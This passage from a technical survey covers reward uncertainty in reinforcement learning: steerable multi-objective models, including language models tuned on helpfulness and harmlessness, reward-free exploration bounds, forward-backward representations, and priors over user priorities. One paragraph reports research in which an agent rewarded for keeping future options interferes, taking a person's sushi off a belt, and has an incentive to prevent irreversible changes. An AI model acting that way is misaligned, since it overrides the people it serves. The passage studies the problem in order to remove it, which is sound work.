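Instead of choosing a short list of policies, a designer can train one neural network that takes both the weights and the state as input. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a weight vector w, lets the network act for a user with those weights, and improves its actions for the reward w · φ.

Experience from one user can also teach the network about others. The dynamics are the same for everyone, so a record of the state, the action, the basis rewards and the next state is valid for any weights. If Q(s, a, w) is the network's estimate of the value of action a for a user with weights w, the training target is

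w · φ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, w)

The algorithm can calculate this target for any number of values of w from the same record. In the robot arm experiment, Barreto and colleagues similarly used every step to train the successor features of all four policies.

Reusing records has limits. A patient who cares only about symptoms will rarely get D, so their records show little about what D does. Relabelling those records with w = 1 changes the reward but does not add the missing outcomes. Some learning algorithms also require data from the current policy. They need a correction before using one patient's records for another, because the policy would have acted differently with other weights.

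The choice of training weights also matters. Kim and colleagues note that developers of steerable models commonly draw these weights at random. If the weights for 19 objectives are drawn uniformly from all weight vectors, only about one draw in 14,000 gives any objective more than half the total weight. Training would then include almost no users with one overriding priority. A similar problem can arise with two objectives if their units are badly matched, as in the schizophrenia example with the rescaled BMI reward.

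Abdelfattah and colleagues choose the weights more deliberately. One part of their system proposes the preferences for which its policies' performance is most uncertain, and another part improves the policies for those preferences. The system keeps a small number of "steppingstone" policies, each a starting point for an interval of preferences.

Even with well-chosen weights, the network has to learn the jumps that Kubo and colleagues pointed out at switching points. A small error in the switching point between A and B loses little, because A and B are worth almost the same there. If the network keeps recommending A up to w = 0.5, the patient at that weight loses 0.05. The loss is larger if the network skips B.

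A low average error over the training weights does not rule out a large loss for a few users. The designer can find some of these losses by treating the network as a library of policies, entering a range of weights, measuring the return vector each one produces, and looking for users who would do better with someone else's weights. If a patient with w = 0.7 does better with the policy for w = 0.6, the system can enter 0.6 for them. PALM's upper limits on the best value could then show how much any user might still be losing, if the designer can solve the problem accurately for a few weights.

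### Language models with adjustable weights

Developers of language models often have several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For a given weight vector, they can train the model to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ · (expected reward i) − β · KL(trained model, original model)

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty described earlier. The penalty does not depend on w, so the value of a fixed model is still a straight line in w, and the best value is still convex.

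The penalty changes what a coverage set looks like. In a simple example, the original model chooses evenly between two responses, one of which earns a reward of 1 on the first objective and the other a reward of 1 on the second. With β = 1, the best probability of the first response falls smoothly from 0.73 at w = 0 to 0.27 at w = 1. Every weight has its own best model, so no finite list is complete, but a short list can come close. With only the models for w = 0 and w = 1, the largest loss is 0.11. Adding the original model, which is best for w = 0.5, reduces it to about 0.03.

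Training a separate model for every weighting of the rewards takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a few models. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups. The developer trains one model for each reward, all from the same original model, and then averages their parameters using the user's weights. The result is a single model the same size as the original.

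We have reason to expect averaging the models' parameters to work when the models stay close to the original. For a given prompt, the best model for reward rᵢ gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(rᵢ/β). If we raise these probabilities to the powers wᵢ, multiply them together and rescale them to sum to one, we get exactly the best model for the weighted reward. Averaging the parameters has the same effect when a model's scores for the responses are linear in its parameters.

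A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, although it is roughly linear for small changes in them. When the models' parameters differ more, averaging them can produce a model that behaves unlike any of the originals. For example, if an output is the product of two parameters, the settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25.

Developers can also combine the models as the models generate text. MOD (Shi et al., 2024) combines several models' predictions for each next token (a word or part of a word), and a user can change the weights without new training. The result above is exact for the probabilities of whole responses, but combining predictions one token at a time only approximates it. Each response also takes more computation because several models have to run at once.

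Other developers avoid weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes an algorithm that maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A user would then ask for the most helpful model that meets a minimum harmlessness score. A minimum score may be easier to state than an exchange rate, but the user has to know which scores are achievable.

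Kim and colleagues tested PALM with separately trained models and with MOD. The table shows the largest portfolio they report for each task. "Weights tried" is the number of weight vectors for which they trained a model or, with MOD, generated and scored responses.

| Task | Objectives | Model and method | Grid size | Weights tried | Final portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Brevity, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-3B, full training | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
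| Safety Alignment | Better answers, safety | Alpaca-7B, MOD | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | LLaMA-2 7B, MOD | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 of 19 reward scores | Qwen2.5-3B, training a small set of added parameters | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

They compared these portfolios with others of the same size that used evenly spaced or random weights. PALM's largest relative loss was the lowest or close to it in every comparison. Its largest absolute loss was also the lowest, with a few exceptions among small portfolios. The comparison favours PALM in one respect, because it tried 11 or 12 weights to find five HelpSteer models, while the other methods trained only five. With a similar number of training runs, the same search generally did worse with an evenly spaced grid than with PALM's own. The models are small by current standards. The HelpSteer losses come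 from 50 test weights, so the test could have missed a user who loses more.

Evenly spaced weights can be wasteful because different weights may produce nearly the same answer. Asked "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model with equal weights on both objectives gave nearly the same answer as the model with all its weight on the second. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced an answer different from those at both extremes. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They suggest offering a few settings with sample responses, even when the model can accept any weights.

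The HelpSteer experiment also tested what happens when users care about objectives that the designer left out. The researchers built the portfolios from four scores that were not closely related to each other, then evaluated them for users who cared about all 19. The losses increased only moderately, probably because the other scores were related to the chosen four, as quality of life was to symptom control in the schizophrenia data.

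These results do not show how close one steerable model comes to models trained for each weight, because Kim and colleagues measure each loss against the best that the same method can produce. In the two tasks with MOD, a loss of zero would mean only that a few settings are as good as all of MOD's settings. Separately trained models could still be much better. To measure that gap, a developer would have to train separate models for a sample of weights and compare them with the steerable model on the same prompts. The sample should include weights dominated by one priority, because an average over random weights would mostly miss users with such priorities.

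## Learning before any reward is known

The methods described so far compute or train policies from a reward set, a list of objectives or an estimated reward. A designer who doesn't trust any of these can instead learn only the dynamics, then plan once a user supplies a reward.

### Exploring without a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this requires. Their problem has S states, A actions and H steps per episode (an episode could be one patient's course of treatment), and each reward lies between 0 and 1. In the first phase, an algorithm runs episodes in an unknown environment and records the transitions, but no rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from those records alone.

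The procedure has four steps:

1. For each state and each step, set a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward, which are the policies most likely to reach the state. Change them to choose an action at random on arrival, so that the records cover every action.
2. Pick one of these policies at random, run it for an episode and record the transitions. Repeat this many times.
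3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. For each user's reward, solve the ordinary MDP with the estimated probabilities.

Some states are so hard to reach that the records will contain almost no data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they show that the algorithm can ignore the others. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where ε is the error that the designer will accept. There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, and a policy can earn at most H after reaching one of them, so ignoring the insignificant ones changes a policy's value by at most S · H · δ · H = ε/2.

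With enough episodes, the estimated model gives the value of every policy to within ε, for every reward function at once. The best policy in the model is then at most 2ε worse than the optimal policy, by the same argument as for a missing objective.

This guarantee also helps a designer who has a reward set, because most of the earlier methods assume known dynamics. If the designer runs these methods on the estimated model, the maximin policy's worst-case value is within 2ε of the best possible, and the minimax regret policy's maximum regret is within 4ε of the smallest possible.

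In Step 1, the algorithm seeks out every state it can reach, which is harmless in a simulator. In a clinic, its policies would include the treatment plan most likely to cause severe weight gain and the one most likely to cause a relapse. No hospital could run such a trial, so using the approach for patients depends on a good simulator or existing records.

### The price of allowing any reward

Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when ε is small. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². Later algorithms reduced H⁵ to H³, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that H³ is the best possible when the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. When the designer knows in advance the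 single reward to optimize, S² becomes S.

A small example shows where the extra factor of S comes from. Suppose a treatment leads to one of 100 equally likely next states, and 1,000 patients receive it. For a reward chosen before the trial, the designer only has to estimate one average, with a standard error of at most 0.016. Now suppose someone looks at the results and then chooses a reward of 1 for every state that occurred more often than expected and 0 for the rest. The estimate for this reward is too high by about 0.125. Reducing that error to 0.016 takes about 60 times as many patients, because the designer now needs an accurate probability for every next state.

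The proof of the lower bound uses an environment with many such choices. If there is a large reward for reaching one of them, the policy has to go there. Any of them could have this reward, so the algorithm has to learn all of them.

The extra factor arises because the guarantee covers every possible reward at once, including rewards chosen by looking for sampling errors in a trial. No patient chooses priorities that way. Ridel and Cohen also study rewards that come from a limited list the designer fixes before exploring, and there the leading term contains S instead of S².

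*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that exploring once to prepare for any reward takes less data than exploring separately for each reward when the number of rewards exceeds roughly the number of states. The comparison assumes that the designer does not reuse data from one reward for the next.

### Known objectives, unknown weights

The designer usually knows something about the possible rewards. In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of d known objectives, with weights that are unknown during exploration. They call this problem preference-free exploration. Their example is a self-driving car whose future passengers may prefer a steady ride or fast acceleration.

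Their algorithm gives each state and action a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. In each episode it plans for the bonuses alone, so it heads for whatever it has seen least. When a user supplies weights, it plans again from the records, this time with the user's reward plus a smaller bonus. The exploration bonus is larger so that the planning error for any user stays within a constant multiple of the total bonus collected during exploration, which the algorithm can limit. The number of episodes is proportional to

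min(d, S) · H³SA/ε²

and Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of H. Setting d = 1 gives the cost for one known reward. Any reward function is a weighted sum of S × A objectives, one for each state and action, so setting d = SA gives the cost for arbitrary rewards.

The table applies the formula to a treatment with 2 stages, 5 drugs and ε = 0.1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the ratios between the rows are more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

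| What the designer knows | Episodes with 10 states | Episodes with 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Two objectives, but not the weights | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Nothing about the reward | 400,000 | 4 billion |

Knowing the two objectives reduces the number of episodes needed for exploration by a factor of 5 with 10 states and 500 with 1,000. The number of episodes grows with d because the proof covers the possible weights with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but making a guarantee hold for N rewards at once multiplies the number of episodes only by about log N.

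This saving comes from the small number of objectives, not from the convexity of the reward set. A box with a separate interval for each state-action pair is also convex, but it has d = SA, so the bound gives no saving. Wu and colleagues' proof also covers rewards that combine the objectives non-linearly at each step, as long as small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the reward. It does not cover a patient who wants the objectives' totals to be balanced.

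The exploration phase uses only the number of objectives, d. A designer could therefore collect the data first and choose up to d objectives later, as long as the choice does not depend on chance patterns in the data.

The full saving appears only at high accuracy. Wu and colleagues require ε to be sufficiently small, and Ridel and Cohen's bound for a fixed list of rewards shows why this can matter. Its second term, proportional to S²AH⁴/ε, is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.0005 with 1,000 states and 2 stages. With these numbers and ε = 0.1, their bound for a fixed list is only about 6 times lower than their bound for any reward, instead of 1,000 times. These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may do better.

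The CATIE trial described earlier had 1,460 patients, which is unlikely to be enough for a guarantee of this kind, even for one reward. Clinical measurements are also continuous, whereas these bounds require a finite list of states. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that exploration without a reward can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even if the optimal value is always a linear function of known features. The paper obtains better results by assuming that the transition probabilities have a linear form.

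### Forward-backward representations

After either kind of exploration, the designer must still solve a planning problem for each new user. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) moves this planning into training. Researchers call the approach zero-shot reinforcement learning because a new reward requires no further learning or planning. Unlike successor features, it does not need a list of basis rewards.

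The method is based on visitation frequencies. For a policy that starts by taking action a in state s, let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of times that it later takes action a′ in state s′. Storing this number for every pair and every policy is impossible in a large problem, so the method approximates it with two neural networks:

M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)) × ρ(s′, a′)

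Each network outputs a vector of k numbers, and the dot denotes the dot product of the two vectors. The forward network F describes where the policy goes from s, and the backward network B describes how a policy gets to s′. ρ(s′, a′) is the share of the training data with that state and action. The vector z, also of length k, labels the policy, which takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z in each state.

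Training uses recorded transitions and no rewards. The algorithm draws a recorded transition from s₀ to s₁ under action a₀, an unrelated recorded pair (s′, a′), and a random z. The expected visits to (s′, a′) starting from (s₀, a₀) should equal 1 if the two pairs are the same and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the expected visits starting from s₁, where the policy for z chooses the next action. The algorithm adjusts F and B to reduce any mismatch.

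When a user supplies a reward r, the designer computes

z = the average of r(s, a) · B(s, a) over the training data

and runs the policy with that label. The value of this policy is the reward times the visitation frequencies, which by the formula for M is F(s, a, z) · z. The policy already takes the action that maximises this quantity, so no change of action in any state would improve it. In an MDP, that makes it optimal.

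The label is linear in the reward. If z₀ and z₁ are the labels for symptom relief and avoided weight gain, a patient who puts weight w on avoiding weight gain gets the label (1 − w)z₀ + wz₁, and a convex set of rewards becomes a convex set of labels. Touati and Ollivier suggest that a designer who knows something about future rewards should use that knowledge to choose how training labels are drawn. They also allow B to use only part of the state, such as symptoms and body weight. The method can then handle any reward that depends only on those measurements, including non-linear ones. This assumes less than a fixed list of objectives does, but more than allowing any reward.

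In their experiments, one trained system could reach a target in a maze, reach it while avoiding forbidden places, or go to the nearer of two targets, although nobody had specified these tasks in training. In a version of the video game Ms. Pacman with 148 possible target positions, the same approach matched a method trained specifically to reach targets.

### How much the representation loses

The optimality proof requires a perfect approximation, which is possible in a finite problem if k is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that k must be at least the number of state-action pairs. This minimum is 50 for 10 states and 5 actions, but infinite when measurements are continuous. With any smaller k, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated optimal values.

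How much a user loses depends on what they want. Touati and Ollivier explain that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and that a small k preserves broad patterns but blurs local detail. In a maze with k = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its target. The method would probably serve a patient who cares about a broad trend in symptoms better than one who wants to stay just below a particular weight.

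Training may also fail to converge. The policy depends on F, and F must predict that policy's behaviour, so each changes whenever the other does. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof does not apply, although they do not rule out convergence. In a test with three states and three actions, the method had not reached a correct solution after 100,000 training steps.

The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that generated the data, then improves on that policy once. It learned the correct values for that policy in the three-state problem. But one improvement may not be enough to find the best policy for a user whose priorities differ greatly from those behind the data.

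They compared seven methods on ten groups of simulated control tasks. The table shows five of the groups. In the first three, a simulated body has to move in various ways, and the maximum score is about 1,000. The last two are goal-reaching tasks, normally scored by the percentage of successes.

| Tasks | Original method | One-step FB | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
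| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB was the best or close to the best in five of the ten groups. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 24% over the original method, but the caption of its results table reports a factor of 1.4, which matches the average of the ten ratios. No method did well on everything, and most scores on the goal-reaching tasks were low. The comparison does not measure a user's regret because it does not include policies trained separately for each reward.

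The method also builds in assumptions about priorities. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free" because training requires labels z that stand for tasks. Touati and Ollivier draw these labels from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The designer therefore still chooses which users to train for, but this choice is much harder to inspect than a range of priority weights.

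### Records that leave out some actions

Historical records are often the only data available, and they were rarely collected to cover every action. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) shows that, during training, the policy for a label may choose an action that never occurs in the records. If the networks overvalue that action, the records contain nothing to correct the mistake, and the error spreads to earlier states. As the datasets became smaller and less varied, the predicted values rose while the actual results were poor.

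In one test, they removed all leftward moves from a maze dataset. The remaining moves were enough to reach two targets, but the original method reached neither. Their conservative version, which for every label lowers the predicted value of actions missing from the data, reached both. They report that conservative methods did better on poor datasets and no worse on large, varied ones.

In the four-policy example, which patients lose from caution depends on which policy is missing from the records. Suppose the records contain no patients on C, and the model wrongly predicts a return vector of (0.9, 0.9) for it. Every patient then gets C and loses between 0.2 and 0.5. A conservative method avoids C, and no patient loses anything. But if the missing policy is A, caution means that a patient with w = 0 gets B instead and loses 0.3, while patients with w above 3/7 lose nothing. If D is missing,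 only patients with w above 0.75 lose, by up to 0.1.

Conservatism therefore protects users from benefits that the data don't support, but it can't lead to a treatment that nobody recorded. Ridel and Cohen also subtract a penalty for uncertainty when they plan, so the error for each reward depends on how well the data cover the best policy for that reward. A designer with a reward set can use this to decide what data to collect. Good records of A, B and D are enough for every w, whereas a designer who allows any reward needs records of everything.

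The source of the records matters as much as their number. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the dynamics of a simple test problem were hard to learn when all the data came from an optimal policy, because every record contained the same actions and states. If a clinic's doctors have always put symptoms first, its records will be most useful for treating patients with the same priority. *MODULI* (2024) uses a better source for planning for users with different priorities, a public collection of records generated by policies with many different preferences.

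Uneven records can also distort the label z. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) constructs an example in which z mainly reflects the reward where the data are dense and misses rare states that are critical to the task. This could happen with a patient whose main concern is a rare but severe side effect. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which methods that choose z to fit the reward as closely as possible on average can still be inaccurate for the highest rewards and therefore select a policy that is not the best available. Both papers propose other ways to choose z that don't require retraining F and B.

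### What the user has to supply

All of these methods need the user's reward in a usable form. Jeen and colleagues allow either a formula, which an engineer can write for a robot's task, or a set of up to 10,000 states labelled with rewards, but a patient can't rate thousands of health states. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that when the reward comes directly from a user's feedback, no such dataset exists beforehand, so the system has to learn the reward while the user is already relying on it. With two known objectives, the patient needs to supply only one number, w.

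## A probability distribution over priorities instead of a set

Even if a patient never states a value of w, the designer may know which values are common. A reward set leaves this out, so a priority that one patient in a thousand has counts the same as one that half of them have. The designer can instead use a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions a future user might have, and look for the policy with the highest expected value across users.

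### One policy and the average reward

Suppose every user gets the same policy, with visitation frequencies f, and the system learns nothing more about them. Because value is linear in the reward,

E[r · f] = E[r] · f

where E is the average over the prior. The policy's expected value is therefore its value to one user with the average reward function. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, use this to turn the problem into an ordinary MDP. In their navigation tests, training on the average reward was slightly faster than drawing a new reward function for each episode, probably because the training signal was less noisy.

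If R is convex and compact, the average reward function is a member of R, so for this purpose the prior reduces to one point of the set. With w spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and the best policy is B, with an expected value of 0.55. Any other prior with the same average leads to the same choice and expected value. The expected value also doesn't show that patients near w = 0 lose 0.30 by getting B instead of A.

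### What it is worth to know the priorities

If the doctor learns w before choosing a policy, each patient gets V*(w). When w is spread evenly, the average of V*(w) is the area under its graph, 0.627. Knowing the priorities is therefore worth 0.077 per patient. This figure depends on the spread of the prior as well as its average.

| Prior on w | Best single policy | Its expected value | Expected value if w is known | Worth of knowing w |
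|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | B | 0.55 | 0.627 | 0.077 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Even from 0.45 to 0.55 | B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the last row the doctor is still uncertain about w, but learning it would never change the treatment.

Suppose the clinic can use the first visit to find out w, but this delays treatment and reduces its value by c. With the even prior, waiting is worth 0.627 − c and prescribing B at once is worth 0.55, so the clinic should wait if c is below 0.077.

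The worst-case criteria differ widely on when it is worth waiting to learn w. After waiting, a patient with w = 3/7 gets at most 0.543 − c, while the maximin policy guarantees 0.543 without waiting. A maximin designer would therefore not wait for any positive c. A designer who minimises maximum regret would wait for any c up to 0.214, because after waiting every patient's regret is just c.

### Keeping options open

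A policy can also leave choices open until the priorities are known. Suppose the doctor can start with a drug that leads to B or with one that leaves both A and D available. If the doctor never learns w, the drug that leads to B is better under the even prior, since B is worth 0.55 and A only 0.50. If the doctor learns w before the second choice, the other drug is better, since keeping A and D available is worth 0.614 on average.

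The same reasoning applies to an agent that will get another task later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because they can make later tasks impossible. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it. In their method, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. A goal N steps away is worth γ^N, and one the agent can no longer reach is worth 0. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to the average of these values.

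This works only because the agent will know its next task when that task begins. Suppose instead that one fixed policy must serve users who each get a reward of 1 whenever the process is in their own favourite state. If every state is equally likely to be the favourite, the reward averaged over users is the same in every state, so all policies perform equally well.

Valuing all future tasks can also make an agent interfere. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent took the dish off the belt because sushi can't be used in later tasks once it has been eaten. Krakovna and colleagues also analyse a two-state example in which the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.9, the agent has an incentive to prevent the move unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the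 first to be the next goal.

To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible under the default. They prove that, when the dynamics are deterministic, this removes the incentive to interfere. In small grid worlds, the exact version avoided both interference and side effects. A neural-network version interfered in 5% of episodes and caused 0.12 to 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 1 to 3 for an agent without the extra reward. They leave open how to choose a better distribution of future tasks than the uniform one.

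That choice determines which options the agent keeps. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a cooking example in which a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be reversed. One source of evidence assigns a reward of 3 to cake and 0 to toast, the other assigns 0 to cake and 3 to toast, and both assign 1 to pasta.

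If the true reward is a weighted average of the two reward functions, either cake or toast is worth at least 1.5, so pasta is never best. The robot can safely make dough and then ask. But if each number could be wrong independently, cake and toast might both be worth 0, and the robot should keep the flour. The first set of possible rewards is the line segment between the two functions, and the second includes the corners of a box around them. A broader set protects against more errors but leaves the robot less able to proceed with the meal.

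Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract a penalty for lost options when choosing actions. The penalty is how much an action lowers the value still achievable, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the possible rewards. It applies to individual actions rather than whole plans, so the robot can start cooking and pause just before a step that would remove an option.

### Protecting a chosen share of users

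Some designers want more protection than an average gives, without planning for the single worst user. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study percentile criteria. For uncertain rewards, the designer chooses a policy f and a level y together:

maximise y, subject to Pr(r · f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, the policy is worth at least y to 95% of users, and y is as high as possible. The prior can no longer be replaced by its average, even though there is only one policy.

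Suppose 95% of patients have w spread between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rest have w = 1. The best policy for ε = 0.05 is A, which is worth at least 0.56 to the larger group but only 0.2 to the other patients. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach is not fully Bayesian and does not give a bound on performance. The level y is a lower bound for 95% of patients, but there is no limit on how badly the remaining 5% can do.

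The problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It is much easier when the rewards have a normal distribution with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The value of f is then also normally distributed, and the designer maximises

r̄ · f − z · √(fᵀΣf)

where z is 1.645 for ε = 0.05. Standard software can solve this as a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem.

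The formula also gives the worst case over a convex set, an ellipsoid around r̄. If the errors in the rewards are independent and have the same standard deviation, the ellipsoid is a ball. In the earlier example of two actions with estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the ball of radius 0.3 corresponds to ε = 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. A designer can therefore get the same policy by starting from a prior or from a set.

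But the right ellipsoid contains fewer than 95% of the reward functions. With 50 independent rewards, a ball containing 95% of them would need a radius about five times as large. That larger ball protects 95% of users under every policy at once, while the percentile criterion requires this for only one policy. Taking the worst case over a set that contains 95% of users is therefore more cautious than necessary.

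### Sets of priors

*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that the percentile model requires the exact reward distribution. A designer who knows only part of it can use a set of priors and judge each policy by its lowest expected value over that set. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such sets using nested ranges, each with a probability.

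For example, clinicians might be confident that at least 90% of patients have w between 0.1 and 0.3, but know nothing about the rest. The average w must then lie between 0.09, if 90% of patients are at 0.1 and the rest at 0, and 0.37, if 90% are at 0.3 and the rest at 1. A fixed policy's expected value depends only on the average w, so the designer can use the maximin program given earlier with w restricted to this range. This gives A, with an expected value of at least 0.578. The guarantee applies only to the average across patients, and a patient with w = 1 still gets 0.2.

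A convex set of priors gives a convex set of average rewards. A single prior gives one point, and allowing every prior on R gives all of R.

The designer can also combine a set of priors with a percentile. If only the mean and covariance of the rewards are known, the multiplier z for 95% rises from 1.645 to 4.36, because it must cover every distribution with that mean and covariance. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) shows that this case is still a second-order cone program when rewards can take any value, but some other descriptions of the set lead to harder problems.

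### The least favourable prior

A least favourable prior is one that makes the highest achievable expected value as low as possible. In the four-policy example, if everyone gets the same policy, this is any prior with mean w = 3/7, the weight of the least favourable user described earlier. The maximin policy is one of the best policies for that user, so a designer who adopts it acts as if they had a prior under which the average patient has w = 3/7.

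Eysenbach and colleagues search for this prior through a game in which a planner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses a prior. If each responds only to the other's latest choice, the search can cycle. In the four-policy example, the adversary responds to A with w = 1, the planner responds with D, the adversary responds with w = 0, and the planner returns to A. Responding to the average of all the other's past choices avoids the cycle, and the average w approaches 3/7.

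Their algorithm then computes the best policy for this average prior and returns it as the maximin policy. A and B tie under this prior, so it may return A instead of the right mixture. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same problem when the transitions are unknown. Huang and colleagues solve it by keeping an even mixture of the policies from all rounds.

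The last step does work when there is only one best response. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, there are 21 options numbered 0 to 20, and the user's goal is either 0 or a number from 11 to 20. The reward is minus the squared distance from the goal. The least favourable prior puts half the probability on 0 and half on 20, and option 10 is the only best response. A uniform prior over the eleven possible goals leads to option 14, which is much closer to most goals but further from 0. (The paper gives 11 and 16 for these two options, which does not match its own formula.)

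For regret, the least favourable prior also has to be spread over more than one value of w, because regret is zero if all patients have the same priorities and get the best policy for them. In the four-policy example, this prior puts 4/7 of patients at w = 0 and 3/7 at w = 1. Knowing w is then worth 0.757 − 0.543 = 0.214, which equals the minimax regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this equality for finite sets of MDPs. Minimax regret is therefore the most that knowing the priorities could be worth under any prior, so the 0.077 for the even prior can't exceed it.

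### Where a prior could come from

The designer can learn a prior from earlier users. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each person who demonstrates a task has their own reward function, drawn from an unknown population distribution. The demonstrations provide evidence about both the individual reward functions and the population distribution, and the estimated distribution can then serve as a prior for the next user. In simulations, this model produced better policies than one with a single reward function shared by everyone, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations.

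When every user gets the same policy, the designer needs only a rough estimate of the average w. B is best for any average from 0.43 to 0.75. If patients' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a survey of 100 of them would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.03, which is usually enough to choose B. Estimating how much it would help to know each patient's w takes more information, because the benefit depends on the whole distribution.

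However, the survey may mislead if patients at another hospital have different priorities, or if what people say conflicts with what they do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. The usual way to combine two sources of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods, but if the sources strongly favour different reward functions, every reward function looks very unlikely and the result can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore prefer a broader distribution that covers behaviour between what the two sources suggest.

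Without data, designers often use a uniform prior over the weights, but the policy it favours can depend on how the rewards are scaled. On the original scale, B is the best policy. If the designer doubles the scale of symptom relief, a uniform prior on the new weights makes A the best, with an expected value of 0.9 compared with 0.8 for B. The two priors describe different populations, and a designer without data has no reason to prefer either one.

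Kleine Buening and colleagues compared policies based on uniform and worst-case priors in problems where the transitions were unknown and the policy could learn from experience. With 16 possible MDPs, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for the uniform prior. It was designed to, so the result mainly shows how large the difference can be. In a harder problem with infinitely many possible MDPs, they could only approximate the minimax policy, but the approximation was still the most robust of three policies across six priors.

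### The cost of ignoring how common users are

With a set, the designer doesn't have to guess a distribution but still has to choose the set's boundary, and the worst case can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose 99% of patients have w = 0.2 and 1% have w = 1, and the designer allows every w from 0 to 1. The maximin policy gives everyone 0.543. With A, the large group would get 0.68 and the small one 0.2, for an average of 0.675. So for every 100 patients, choosing the maximin policy over A lowers the value for 99 of them by 0.137 each and raises it for one by 0.343. If no patient actually has w = 1 and the designer simply drew the set too widely, the maximin policy benefits no one.

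Some designers would accept this loss to protect a small group, especially if its members have no other source of treatment. Using a prior does not settle whether they should, since maximising the average is also a judgement about how to trade one patient's loss against another's. A narrow prior, like a narrow set, also leaves out users whom the designer did not anticipate.

The designer can use both kinds of information by maximising the expected value subject to a limit on the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a version that Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1952. With the even prior and a limit of 0.25 on the maximum regret, the best policy uses A with probability 1/6 and B otherwise. Its expected value is 0.542, compared with 0.55 for B alone, but the most any patient can expect to lose falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

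## Finding out the priorities when the system is used

Even the best single policy in the four-policy example has a maximum regret of 0.214, because the designer has to choose it without learning anything about the patient. Asking one yes-or-no question, "is w at least 0.5?", lowers the minimax regret to 0.05 or less.

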